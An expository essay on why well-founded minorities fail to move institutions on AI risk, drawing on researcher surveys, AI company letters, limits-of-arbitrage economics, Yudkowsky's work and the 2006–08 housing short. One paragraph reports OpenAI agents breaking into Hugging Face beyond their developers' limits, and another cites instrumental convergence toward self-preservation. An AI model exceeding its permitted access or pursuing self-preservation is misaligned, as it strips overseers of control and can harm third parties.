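# Why a correctly informed minority often fails to shift institutional consensus on AI risk

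## What it means for a minority to be right about AI danger

A minority can be right about a danger and still fail to change what an institution does about it. Economists have studied this problem most closely in financial markets, where traders who know a price is wrong often run out of money, backers or time before they can correct it. People who believe artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, or even kill everyone, have taken their case to investors, forecasters, charitable funders, AI companies and legislators, often with little visible effect on what those institutions do. If they are right, why don't the institutions change course?

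Calling the minority correctly informed assumes that they are right about AI danger, which is disputed. A *well-founded minority* means people whose dissenting view was justified by the evidence available when they held it, whether or not events later bore it out. The *institutional consensus* is the view an organisation acts on, as shown by its spending, plans, rules or published forecasts, whatever its members think in private. This distinction between action and belief matters with AI because several leaders of AI companies voice the same fears as their critics.

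### Three senses of being right

An engineer who gives a bridge a one-in-ten chance of collapse may have read the cracks correctly, and so been justified in her warning, even if the bridge stands for another century. If the bridge did collapse, a neighbour who had predicted it from a dream would have been right about the outcome without any justification. Someone can also be right that a thing will happen but wrong about when.

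How much timing matters depends on the institution. The investors who bet against US housing before 2008 paid premiums every year while prices kept rising, so being two years early could have ruined them. But for a foundation that funds safety research, an early warning is more useful than one that comes just as the danger arrives, because research takes years.

The definition of a well-founded minority is based on whether the evidence justifies its view, because only that can be judged before the event. However, informed people disagree about what the evidence justifies, and later events may not settle the disagreement.

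### Which claims can be checked so far

One part of the case, the expectation of fast progress, has already proved correct. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

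Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. According to Todd, a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

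Evidence on whether developers can control their systems is more mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The breach supports the claim that capable agents can get past the limits their developers set, but it falls far short of a permanent loss of control.

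We don't yet know whether AI will cause human extinction. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, told readers that "the risk from present models is low" but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His estimate concerns later models, so the good behavior of today's models does not refute it.

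Waiting to see whether AI causes extinction is a weaker test of forecasts than one might hope. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 5% chance and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives the ten years, the result favours the lower estimate by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. An observer who began by finding the two forecasters equally credible would end at roughly 51 to 49. Survival would be stronger evidence against a forecast of 70%, favouring the 5% forecast over it by about 3.2 to 1. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Any useful test therefore has to rely on evidence that arrives before a catastrophe, such as incidents, experiments and the quality of the arguments.

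A good record on the speed of AI progress makes someone more credible about danger, but only up to a point. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put common objections to 111 AI experts. Of these, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Fast progress weakens that objection. But it doesn't affect the objections that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which 37% agreed with, or that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, which 35% agreed with.

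### Who counts as the minority

Grace and colleagues worded their question about extinction in several ways. They gave each respondent the question about overall long-run impact and one of the three more specific questions.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
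| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The means exceed the medians because a few people gave very high figures. Respondents who saw the wording in the second row gave higher answers, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and should therefore have the lower probability. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, and those who did may differ from those who did not. The 5% is better read as a sign that many researchers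 take the possibility seriously than as a measurement of the risk.

Whether the worried researchers were a minority in 2023 depends on how one defines worry. Asked about AI's long-run impact, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance, and about one in ten gave 25% or more. Some 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but only about 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. More than half attributed public concern about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

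Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The question differs from the one asked in 2023, so the two percentages do not show how much, if at all, opinion has moved.

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use and 8.8% misinformation. This is compatible with the 5% median, because a person can think extinction has a one-in-twenty chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

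People with similar training disagree widely about AI risk, and Field found that experts' beliefs form two clusters. Some experts regard AI as a controllable tool, and others expect it to become an agent that people cannot control. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The least concerned respondents also knew least about the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as self-preservation.

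The correlation between studying AI danger and worrying about it would appear even if reading changed nobody's mind, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it, and people who already fear it choose safety research as a career. Some sceptics may not have done the reading, but the correlation does not show that this is why they are sceptical. The sample is also weak on this point, since safety researchers made up 9.3% of it and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

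A poll at Harvard University in March 2026 gives some evidence of how hearing the argument affects people's views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people with little prior familiarity raised their estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it, but ten people are too few to show much. The starting estimate is more informative. People who chose to attend such a talk began around 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers, although they were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

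Comparisons across groups can also go wrong because "catastrophe" has no fixed meaning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The threshold for catastrophe was around a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far below extinction, so these estimates can't be compared directly with a 5% estimate for extinction.

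Most Americans are uneasy about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". But thinking that AI is developing too fast is a much weaker position than expecting it to end humanity.

The leaders of AI companies are the strangest case. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers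 call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

Individual researchers have gone further. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of extinction risk besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates differ in time frame and conditions, averaging them would make no sense.

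Inside the leading AI companies, the people who fear catastrophe include some of the top executives. They are a minority only in the sense that the companies' spending and plans are based on a different view.

### Three rival explanations

One explanation is that constraints keep dissenters who are right from acting on their views. They may lose their job, reputation or money if they speak up, and even an executive who agrees with them may be unable to act alone. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. If this explanation is right, people should voice more fear in private than in public, and their behaviour should change when the constraints ease. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers tone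 down in the press the fears they express privately. His account fits this explanation, but it comes from one departing employee.

The minority may also have failed to persuade because its evidence was too weak. If so, careful people who have read the arguments and lose nothing by changing their minds should remain unconvinced. Forecasting panels come closest to testing this. The dissenters could still be reasonable, since two reasonable people with different starting assumptions about new technologies can read the same incidents and estimate the risk at 10% and 1%. An institution that sides with the lower estimate has not necessarily failed.

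The dissenters may also have had influence, but not the kind they wanted. People worried about AI safety left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Coxon now describes the two companies as racing each other towards systems that may be impossible to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A history that records only whether development slowed would miss this effect.

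The explanations can be true at the same time, and an institution that hasn't changed its position may not fit any of them neatly. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. A government could fully accept the dissenters' estimate of the danger and still decide that falling behind is worse. Others weigh these risks differently. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership.

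### The selection problem

Well-known stories about ignored experts are a biased sample. People write books about the few investors who foresaw the housing crash and forget the many who predicted crashes that never came. Readers of those books could easily conclude that being ignored is a sign of insight.

Being ignored is evidence that a dissenter is right only if the institution rejects correct warnings more often than mistaken ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of 100 dissenters are right, and that an institution ignores 60% of those who are right and 90% of those who are wrong. It then ignores six correct dissenters and 81 mistaken ones. About 7% of the ignored dissenters are right, compared with 10% of the original group, so an ignored dissenter is slightly less likely to be right than dissenters in general, even though the institution missed most of the correct warnings.

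The same bias affects stories about AI forecasts. Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". This one case is weak evidence of how often such bold predictions come true. Forecasts that a whole panel recorded in advance are better evidence, because the record includes the misses as well as the hits. But most of the questions Todd scored depended on the same trend, so a forecaster who guessed high every time would have done well over those 18 months.

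## Why a trader who is right may fail to correct a price

A financial market seems like the easiest place for a well-founded minority to prevail, because a trader doesn't have to persuade anybody. Someone who knows that a share is worth less than its price can sell it, and the selling pushes the price down. An *arbitrageur* is a trader who bets that a mispriced asset will return to its true value. If arbitrageurs' trades correct the mispricing, prices soon reflect what the best-informed people know, however few they are.

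The economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama gave the classic argument that informed traders correct prices in the 1950s and 1960s. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, summarise it in two steps. When some traders misjudge an asset, better-informed traders trade against them and drive the price back towards the asset's true value. The mistaken traders buy high and sell low, so they lose money and eventually disappear from the market.

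Textbooks also describe arbitrage as needing no capital and carrying no risk, since the arbitrageur buys and sells the same thing at the same moment. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that even a simple arbitrage can require capital and carry risk. Suppose a contract to deliver certain German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If both prices move to 242,500, she makes 2,500 marks on each contract. But the Frankfurt price could first rise to 250,000, and the exchange there would then demand another 5,000 marks from her. If she can't find the money, she has to close her position at a loss, even though she is still right that the two prices will meet.

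Thousands of small traders, each risking very little money, could avoid this problem. But Shleifer and Vishny argue that the people who can spot such errors are few and highly specialised, and that they mostly trade with money from banks, endowments and wealthy individuals who don't understand the trade.

### How a fund can be right and go broke

Shleifer and Vishny's model has three periods and one asset, whose true value is V. The arbitrageurs know V, but their clients and the *noise traders*, who trade on mistaken beliefs, do not. In period 1 the noise traders are too pessimistic, which lowers the price by S1. In period 2 they may correct their mistake, which returns the price to V, or their pessimism may deepen to S2. In period 3 everyone learns V and the price equals it. An arbitrageur who can hold the asset until then is therefore certain to profit.

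The market has one unit of the asset, so its price is simply the total amount that people spend on it. Noise traders spend V minus the shock, and arbitrageurs add whatever they invest. If the funds start with F1 and invest D1 of it, the prices are:

p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2

Here F2 is the money the funds still have in period 2, all of which they invest, because the price is now sure to rise. How much they have depends on their clients:

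F2 = F1 − aD1(1 − p2/p1)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of its value that the asset lost between the two periods, and a measures how strongly clients react to that loss. If a is 0, clients replace whatever the fund lost. If a is 1, the fund bears its loss but clients withdraw nothing. If a is above 1, clients also withdraw money, which is known as *redemption*. The price in period 2 appears in both equations, so a lower price causes redemptions, which force the funds to sell, and the sales lower the price further.

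In this example, V = 1, F1 = D1 = 0.2, S1 = 0.3 and S2 = 0.4. The price in period 1 is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the funds hold 22% of the asset. The table shows the outcome if the noise traders' pessimism deepens. The row for a = 1.2 is Shleifer and Vishny's own example, and the other rows apply the same formulas.

| Clients' reaction (a) | Price in period 2 | Money left in the funds | Share of the asset the funds hold | Profit from buying in period 2 and waiting |
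|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 22% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 21% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 17% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0% | 67% |

With a = 3, the asset loses a third of its price. The funds lose a third of their money with it, and their clients withdraw the rest. The funds were right about V and know that anyone who buys now will make 67%, but they have no money left to buy with. The price is therefore 0.60, the same as if nobody had known V.

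Clients who withdraw their money after a loss are behaving sensibly. They see only that the fund has lost money, which could be due to chance, the mood of other traders or a bad manager. If they knew that all managers were equally able, they would conclude that the asset had become a better bargain. The more managers differ in ability, the more clients can infer about their own manager from a loss, and the more reason they have to leave.

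Managers can anticipate redemptions, and this weakens the correction even if no client ever leaves. With a = 1.2, funds invest everything in period 1 only if they put the chance of deeper pessimism below about 35%. If the chance is 50%, they keep some cash back, and the price in period 1 is 0.874 instead of 0.9. With a = 3, the threshold falls to about one in six.

Funds can protect themselves by barring withdrawals, and some hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors) did so for one to three years. But these terms also trap clients with bad managers, which is why Shleifer and Vishny thought they were uncommon, and they don't stop lenders from demanding repayment. A fund with a long record of success has more patient clients, so it has more money to invest when prices are furthest from their true values. Clients who react strongly to a fund's results can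 also help, because if a price recovers gradually, the first gains attract new money, which speeds up the rest of the correction.

Shleifer and Vishny give the historical example of US bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many investors who specialised in cheap shares bought them as they fell, lost most of the money they managed and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of these investors' funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

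Better evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which is covered in Franzoni's lecture notes, *Limits of Arbitrage* (2026). Hedge funds cut their shareholdings by 12% in the worst quarters of 2007 and by 31% in those of 2008. Investor withdrawals and pressures from borrowing explain 78% of this selling. Mutual funds, which did not borrow heavily, barely sold. Michael Burry, who bet against US housing before the crash, also had to resist clients who wanted their money back.

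### Other people's mistakes as a source of risk

Even an arbitrageur whose clients never leave may hold back if she has to sell before other traders correct their mistakes. Those mistakes may get worse before she sells, a danger De Long and colleagues call *noise trader risk*. They isolated it in a model with two assets that pay the same fixed dividend, r, forever. People can create or cancel units of one asset at will, so its price is always 1. The supply of the other is fixed, but it should also cost 1 because it pays the same dividend.

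Investors in the model buy when young and sell when old. Whoever buys the second asset must therefore sell it to the next generation, and nobody can predict how optimistic that generation's noise traders will be. The price of the second asset is:

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ\*)/(1 + r) + μρ\*/r − 2γμ²σ²/[r(1 + r)²]

Noise traders make up a fraction μ of investors. They currently overestimate the asset's future price by ρ, and on average by ρ\*. The variance of their error is σ², and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The second term on the right-hand side is the effect of the noise traders' present mood, and the third is the effect of their usual optimism. The last term lowers the price to compensate investors for risk. Dividends never change in this model, so the only risk comes from the noise traders' changing opinions, and the last term would be zero if σ² were zero.

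If noise traders are optimistic on average, they hold more of the risky asset than informed investors do. They can then earn more on average for bearing a risk that they created themselves, which undermines Friedman's claim that mistaken traders go broke.

The result depends on how long investors can wait. An investor who can wait long enough could buy cheaply and hold the shares until the pessimism passes. Professional managers can seldom do this, because clients judge them every year or quarter. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of shares that are cheap relative to the company's assets. A diversified portfolio of them had beaten the US market over one year only about 60% of the time, but did so much more reliably over five years. A manager with a short track record may not survive the bad years.

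### When the doubters can't sell

Traders bet against an overpriced asset by taking a *short position*, which gains when the asset's price falls. They usually do this by borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later at a lower price. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller argued that when short selling is difficult, optimists set the price.

Suppose 100 investors value a share at prices spread evenly from $50 to $150, but only 20 shares exist and each investor can buy at most one. The 20 most optimistic investors buy them at about $130. The other 80 can only decline to buy, so the price stays above the average valuation of $100. If valuations ranged from $0 to $200 instead, the average would stay the same but the price would rise to $160. Short selling would let the doubters add to the supply and bring the price down.

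In a well-known case from March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, and promised to give its shareholders 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share later that year. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) reports that Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share had to be worth at least $145, but 3Com shares closed at $81.81. At these prices, the rest of 3Com was valued at minus $22 billion, and the mispricing lasted about two months.

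Anyone could do the arithmetic and see the trade, which was to buy 3Com, sell Palm short and wait. But few Palm shares were available to borrow, and Franzoni puts the borrowing fee at 30% a year. That fee is a *carry cost*, which a trader pays each year to hold a position even if prices don't move.

A trader may also have to wait a long time for the price to correct. Franzoni describes a study of 82 cases from 1985 to 2000 in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in another company. The gap took 236 days to close on average, with a range from one day to more than seven years. In about 30% of cases the prices never converged as expected, for example because of a bankruptcy or takeover, so traders who had calculated the gap correctly could still lose money.

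It is less clear whether limits on short selling generally make prices too high. Bai, Chang and Wang (2006), in *Asset Prices Under Short-Sale Constraints*, call the evidence inconclusive, and their model offers a possible reason. When short sellers who know bad news can't trade, less-informed buyers know the price may not reflect that news, so they may pay less. The price can therefore be too high or too low, but in both cases it reflects less of what informed people know.

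### Waiting for everyone else

Informed traders may leave a wrong price alone even when they can sell short and together have enough money to correct it. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, assume that no trader can move the price alone and that it corrects only once a certain fraction of the informed traders have acted. In their model, traders notice the error one after another, and none knows how many noticed it before her.

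Suppose 100 traders discover the error, one each day, and 60 must act before the price moves. A trader who discovers it today doesn't know whether she is the first, in which case 59 more days will pass before enough people know, or the hundredth, in which case the correction could come at any moment. She pays carry costs for weeks if she acts too early and misses the profit if she acts too late. *Synchronization risk*, the risk of acting before enough others act to move the price, makes each trader wait a while, so the error persists even after enough people know about it to correct it.

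Every trader may eventually know that the price is wrong, and know that the others know, but still be unsure whether the others know that everyone knows. The price takes longer to correct when carry costs are higher, when news spreads more slowly and when more traders must act. A larger error shortens the delay, because waiting then puts more profit at risk. Abreu and Brunnermeier also find that it can make sense for traders to ignore important information if other traders are ignoring it.

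*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models an overpriced asset whose price grows faster than money invested elsewhere. Informed traders know the price will crash, but they make the most by holding the asset until just before it does. Because they discovered the overpricing at different times, they plan to sell at different times, and the bubble survives. Even minor news can then cause a crash if it prompts them all to sell at once.

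The technology bubble of the late 1990s offers some evidence that professionals behave like this. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the shareholdings that 53 hedge fund managers reported to the US financial regulator between 1998 and 2000. When technology shares peaked in March 2000, the managers had 31% of their share portfolios in the most expensive ones, which made up 21% of the whole market. They had gone from 16% to 29% in a single quarter of 1999.

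The reports left out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated them from the funds' returns and found that they did not offset the technology holdings. The managers also seem to have traded skilfully, since they tended to sell individual technology shares before prices fell, and a portfolio copying their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter.

The managers in the sample owned only about 0.3% of all US shares, so they can't have caused the bubble, and Brunnermeier and Nagel describe their work as a case study more than a formal test. Still, the result suggests that constraints don't explain everything. A shortage of money or of shares to borrow could have kept hedge funds from betting against technology stocks, but it wouldn't have led them to buy those stocks.

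Two of the best-known managers failed in opposite ways. Tiger Management refused to hold technology shares, and its clients withdrew so much money that it closed in March 2000, just as the bubble burst. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's largest fund, bet on a crash in 1999, which was too early, then bought technology shares and held them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said after the crash. He resigned in April 2000.

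### From markets to institutions

Shleifer and Vishny point out that, within an organisation, a boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability may close her position when it loses money, before anyone can know whether she was right. He can't judge the trade itself, so he treats the loss as evidence of her ability. A similar problem can arise in a ministry, a foundation or an AI company, where nobody trades anything.

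| In a market | In an institution |
|---|---|
| Price | Policy, meaning what the institution spends, plans or publishes |
| Capital | A dissenter's money and standing |
| A loss while the price is still wrong | A warning that has not yet come true |
| Carry cost | What it costs each year to go on dissenting, such as missed promotions |
| Redemption | Dismissal, or the loss of a grant |
| The date when price and value converge | The arrival of evidence that settles the dispute |

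Here, a corresponds to how much standing a dissenter loses for each year in which the danger doesn't appear. Someone who correctly warns of a disaster ten years away will look wrong for nine years. If her colleagues react as strongly as the clients in the last row of the model, she will have lost her position before the evidence arrives. Permanent posts and long grants, like a ban on withdrawals, guard against this but also protect people who are wrong. Colleagues who agree with her have a reason to keep quiet, because being wrong alone harms a career more than being wrong with the majority. Following the majority for this reason is called *reputational herding*.

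Miller's argument may apply to hiring. An engineer who thinks an AI company is reckless can refuse to work there, but this has little effect if someone else takes the job. The people who accept will tend to be more optimistic than the profession as a whole, and they make the company's decisions. The company would then be optimistic even if it never punished a dissenter.

Synchronization risk carries over most directly. Employees who share a worry may each wait for others to speak first. A public letter helps because everyone who signs can see how many others have signed, and knows that the others can see it too. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gained that knowledge, whether or not the letter changed any policy.

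Joining a leading AI company can also resemble riding a bubble. A person who expects AI to become dangerous might still join, hoping to gain money or influence now and to change course before it is too late. That requires judging the last safe moment correctly, which Druckenmiller failed to do. The motive may differ from that of the hedge funds that bought internet shares, though, because some of these people believe that their presence makes the technology safer.

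The comparison between markets and institutions fails because an institution's view of AI risk has no traded price. Traders can compare a price with their own estimate of value and eventually find out who was right, but nobody can measure how far a company's safety policy is from the correct one, and the evidence that would settle the question may never come.

A dissenter who persuades an institution also earns no automatic profit. An arbitrageur who is right makes money and can bet more next time, so markets tend to shift money towards people who have been right, at least when they stay solvent long enough. A dissenter's colleagues may take the credit for her advice, and if the institution follows it and avoids the disaster, she may seem to have exaggerated. Institutions therefore shift influence towards people who have been right only if someone keeps a record of who warned of what.

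Dissenters have an easier task than traders in another respect. Repeating an argument takes little effort, and one convinced chief executive or minister can change a policy in a day. In 1999 the shares on the Nasdaq exchange were worth more than $5 trillion, and convincing one person could not have brought them to their true value. So if a dissenter gets a fair hearing from someone who has the power to act and nothing to lose by agreeing, but fails to convince them, that is some evidence that her case is weak. A trader's failure to move a price is much weaker evidence that the trader is wrong.

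Shleifer and Vishny assumed that their arbitrageurs know the true value. In practice, a fund's clients can't tell whether it is losing money because it is early or because it is wrong. The model explains how a minority can be right and still fail, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular minority that failed was right.

### When an outsider can expect to know better

The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he asks when a dissenter can reasonably expect to know better than the experts or institutions in charge.

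His answer depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. A market is *efficient* if nobody can predict its prices better than the market does. It is *inexploitable* if nobody can profit from its errors, even if people can see them. A housing market can be inexploitable without being efficient, because someone who thinks the houses in a city cost too much can't borrow a few and sell them short. A system is *adequate* if it takes the available opportunities to achieve some goal, such as saving lives at low cost.

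A medical research system could be inadequate and still be hard for an outsider to improve. Researchers compete hard for publications and grants. If testing a cheap treatment would earn them neither, the treatment may go untested for years, and an outsider who notices this will struggle to find anyone with a reason to act. So Yudkowsky thinks it is often much easier to see that an institution is wrong than to do anything about it.

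He gives three general reasons why institutions fail in this way. Decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well. They may be unable to tell which of their advisers have the right information. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve alone, although all of them would be better off if they changed together. The pressure on AI companies and countries not to slow down alone is an example of the third.

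Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He sided with economists who believed the bank was creating too little money, costing Japan trillions of dollars in lost growth. He thought an outsider could reasonably believe this because the bank's governors had little to gain personally from getting the policy right, and no trader could make money by correcting it. A new governor loosened the policy in 2013 and growth picked up, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. But this is weak evidence, because many other things affect a country's growth.

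A more modest example is his wife's winter depression, which the standard treatment, a light box, had not cured. He filled their home with more than a hundred bright bulbs, and it seemed to work. He had found no study of this approach.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning can be used to justify overconfidence. Almost any institution has some bad incentives, so a crank can almost always use them to explain why the experts have ignored him. Showing that an institution could easily be wrong also doesn't show that it is wrong on a particular question. A central bank's governors may have chosen the right policy even if they had no personal stake in doing so.

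Yudkowsky replies that a rule of deferring to the consensus wouldn't restrain cranks, because they would ignore it, and would only stop careful people from using arguments they can check. He also tries to estimate how often a sensible person should expect to beat the consensus. He thinks picking the right side in an existing dispute between experts should be fairly common, and that someone might piece together a better solution to a personal problem, as he did with the lights, about once a year. But most people should expect to improve substantially on their civilisation's knowledge no more than twice in a lifetime, even with years of work, and anyone who claims to have done it more than ten times is probably a crank. He advises readers to make bets, run experiments and admit mistakes quickly, and to spend most of their time on the subject rather than on theories about why the experts are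 biased.

This is a good answer for problems that give quick feedback. If the lights hadn't helped, Yudkowsky would have known within weeks. His claim that advanced AI would probably kill everyone is much harder to test, and by his own reckoning people should expect to get such judgements right very rarely. He can bet on how fast AI will progress or on whether companies will lose control of particular systems, but if he bet on extinction and was right, he wouldn't be alive to collect.

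## The investors who bet against US housing, 2006 to 2008

The investors who bet against US housing could expect to learn within a few years whether they were right, because borrowers would either keep paying their mortgages or stop. But the investors had to stay solvent until then, which is why their bet is the best-known test of the limits to arbitrage.

Michael Burry, John Paulson, Greg Lippmann and Howie Hubler all correctly expected the weakest mortgage bonds to fail. Burry nearly lost his fund before his bet paid off. Paulson made billions. Lippmann made $1.5 billion for a bank that lost $4.5 billion on mortgages overall, and Hubler lost about $9 billion.

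### How to bet against a mortgage

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor credit record. Banks bought thousands of these loans, pooled them and sold bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments. From 2004 to 2008, US institutions issued nearly $2.5 trillion of bonds backed by home loans, according to a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

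Each pool backed several bonds, called *tranches*, ranked by safety. When borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche absorbed the losses until it was worthless, and then the next one up did. The top tranches carried the highest rating, AAA. A tranche with the much lower BBB rating might start to lose value once the pool had lost 4% and be worthless once it had lost 6%, so a fairly small rise in defaults could destroy it.

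Banks also bought BBB tranches from many pools and combined them in a *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO), which they then cut into new tranches. Many of these received AAA ratings, on the theory that mortgages in different places would not default together. Sihan Shu, who worked for Paulson, doubted this. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official US inquiry into the crash, that every pool held much the same mix of loans from California, Florida and New York, so combining them spread the risk very little. His evidence is in *The Madness*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report.

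Someone who distrusted these bonds could decline to buy them, but had almost no direct way to bet against them. *The Big Short* (Dorf, 2010), a comment on Michael Lewis's book of the same name, explains that the bonds did not trade on an exchange, so investors could not short them like ordinary shares. According to The New York Review of Books, Burry and another fund manager, Steve Eisman, both looked for a way to bet against the bonds and at first found none. They could short the shares of mortgage lenders or housebuilders, but a lender's profits could grow for years while its loans were going bad.

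A *credit default swap* solved this problem. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a bond fails. It works like insurance, except that the buyer doesn't have to own the bond. Banks had sold swaps on company and government bonds since the 1990s, but they standardised them for mortgages only in 2005 (Fostel and Geanakoplos, 2012, *Tranching, CDS, and Asset Prices*). The trade body for such contracts published its template on 21 June 2005, according to a press release in the FCIC archive. Under the new contract, the seller paid out bit by bit as losses reached the bond.

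In January 2006 a group of banks launched the ABX, a set of indices based on the prices of mortgage swaps, with a separate index for each of five ratings. An index fell when more investors wanted protection. Doubters could now bet against a whole class of mortgage bonds at once, and everyone else could see the price.

### What the bet cost while nothing happened

Suppose a fund with $500 million buys swaps on $1 billion of bonds at a premium of 2% a year. It pays $20 million a year, or 4% of its capital, so after three years it has spent 12%. If the bonds then become worthless, it receives $1 billion, twice what it started with. Ignoring interest, three years of premiums are worth paying if the chance of that outcome is above 6%. The bet can therefore be a good one even for an investor who thinks it will probably lose.

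Clients would see losses beyond the premium in the fund's results. If new swaps on the same bonds become cheaper, the old ones lose value, because the fund must keep paying more than the going rate. With four years left, a fall in the going rate from 2% to 1.5% reduces the position's value by roughly $20 million. The fund would then report a loss of 8% for the year, although nothing had weakened its argument.

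Investors could not look up the price of a particular bond on an exchange, so the bank that had sold the swap usually supplied the swap's current value, known as the *mark*. The bank also stood to gain from a low mark, which could require the fund to give the bank more money as security.

### Michael Burry and his clients

Burry was a doctor who left medicine to run Scion Capital, a hedge fund in California. In *Missteps to Mayhem*, a lecture at Vanderbilt University, Burry (2011) described forming his view from filings that anybody could read. By the summer of 2005, interest-only loans often made up more than 40% of a subprime pool, compared with 10% a year earlier. Many borrowers paid a low introductory rate that would soon jump. They could cope by refinancing only while house prices kept rising, so in 2005 Burry expected a crisis to begin no later than 2007.

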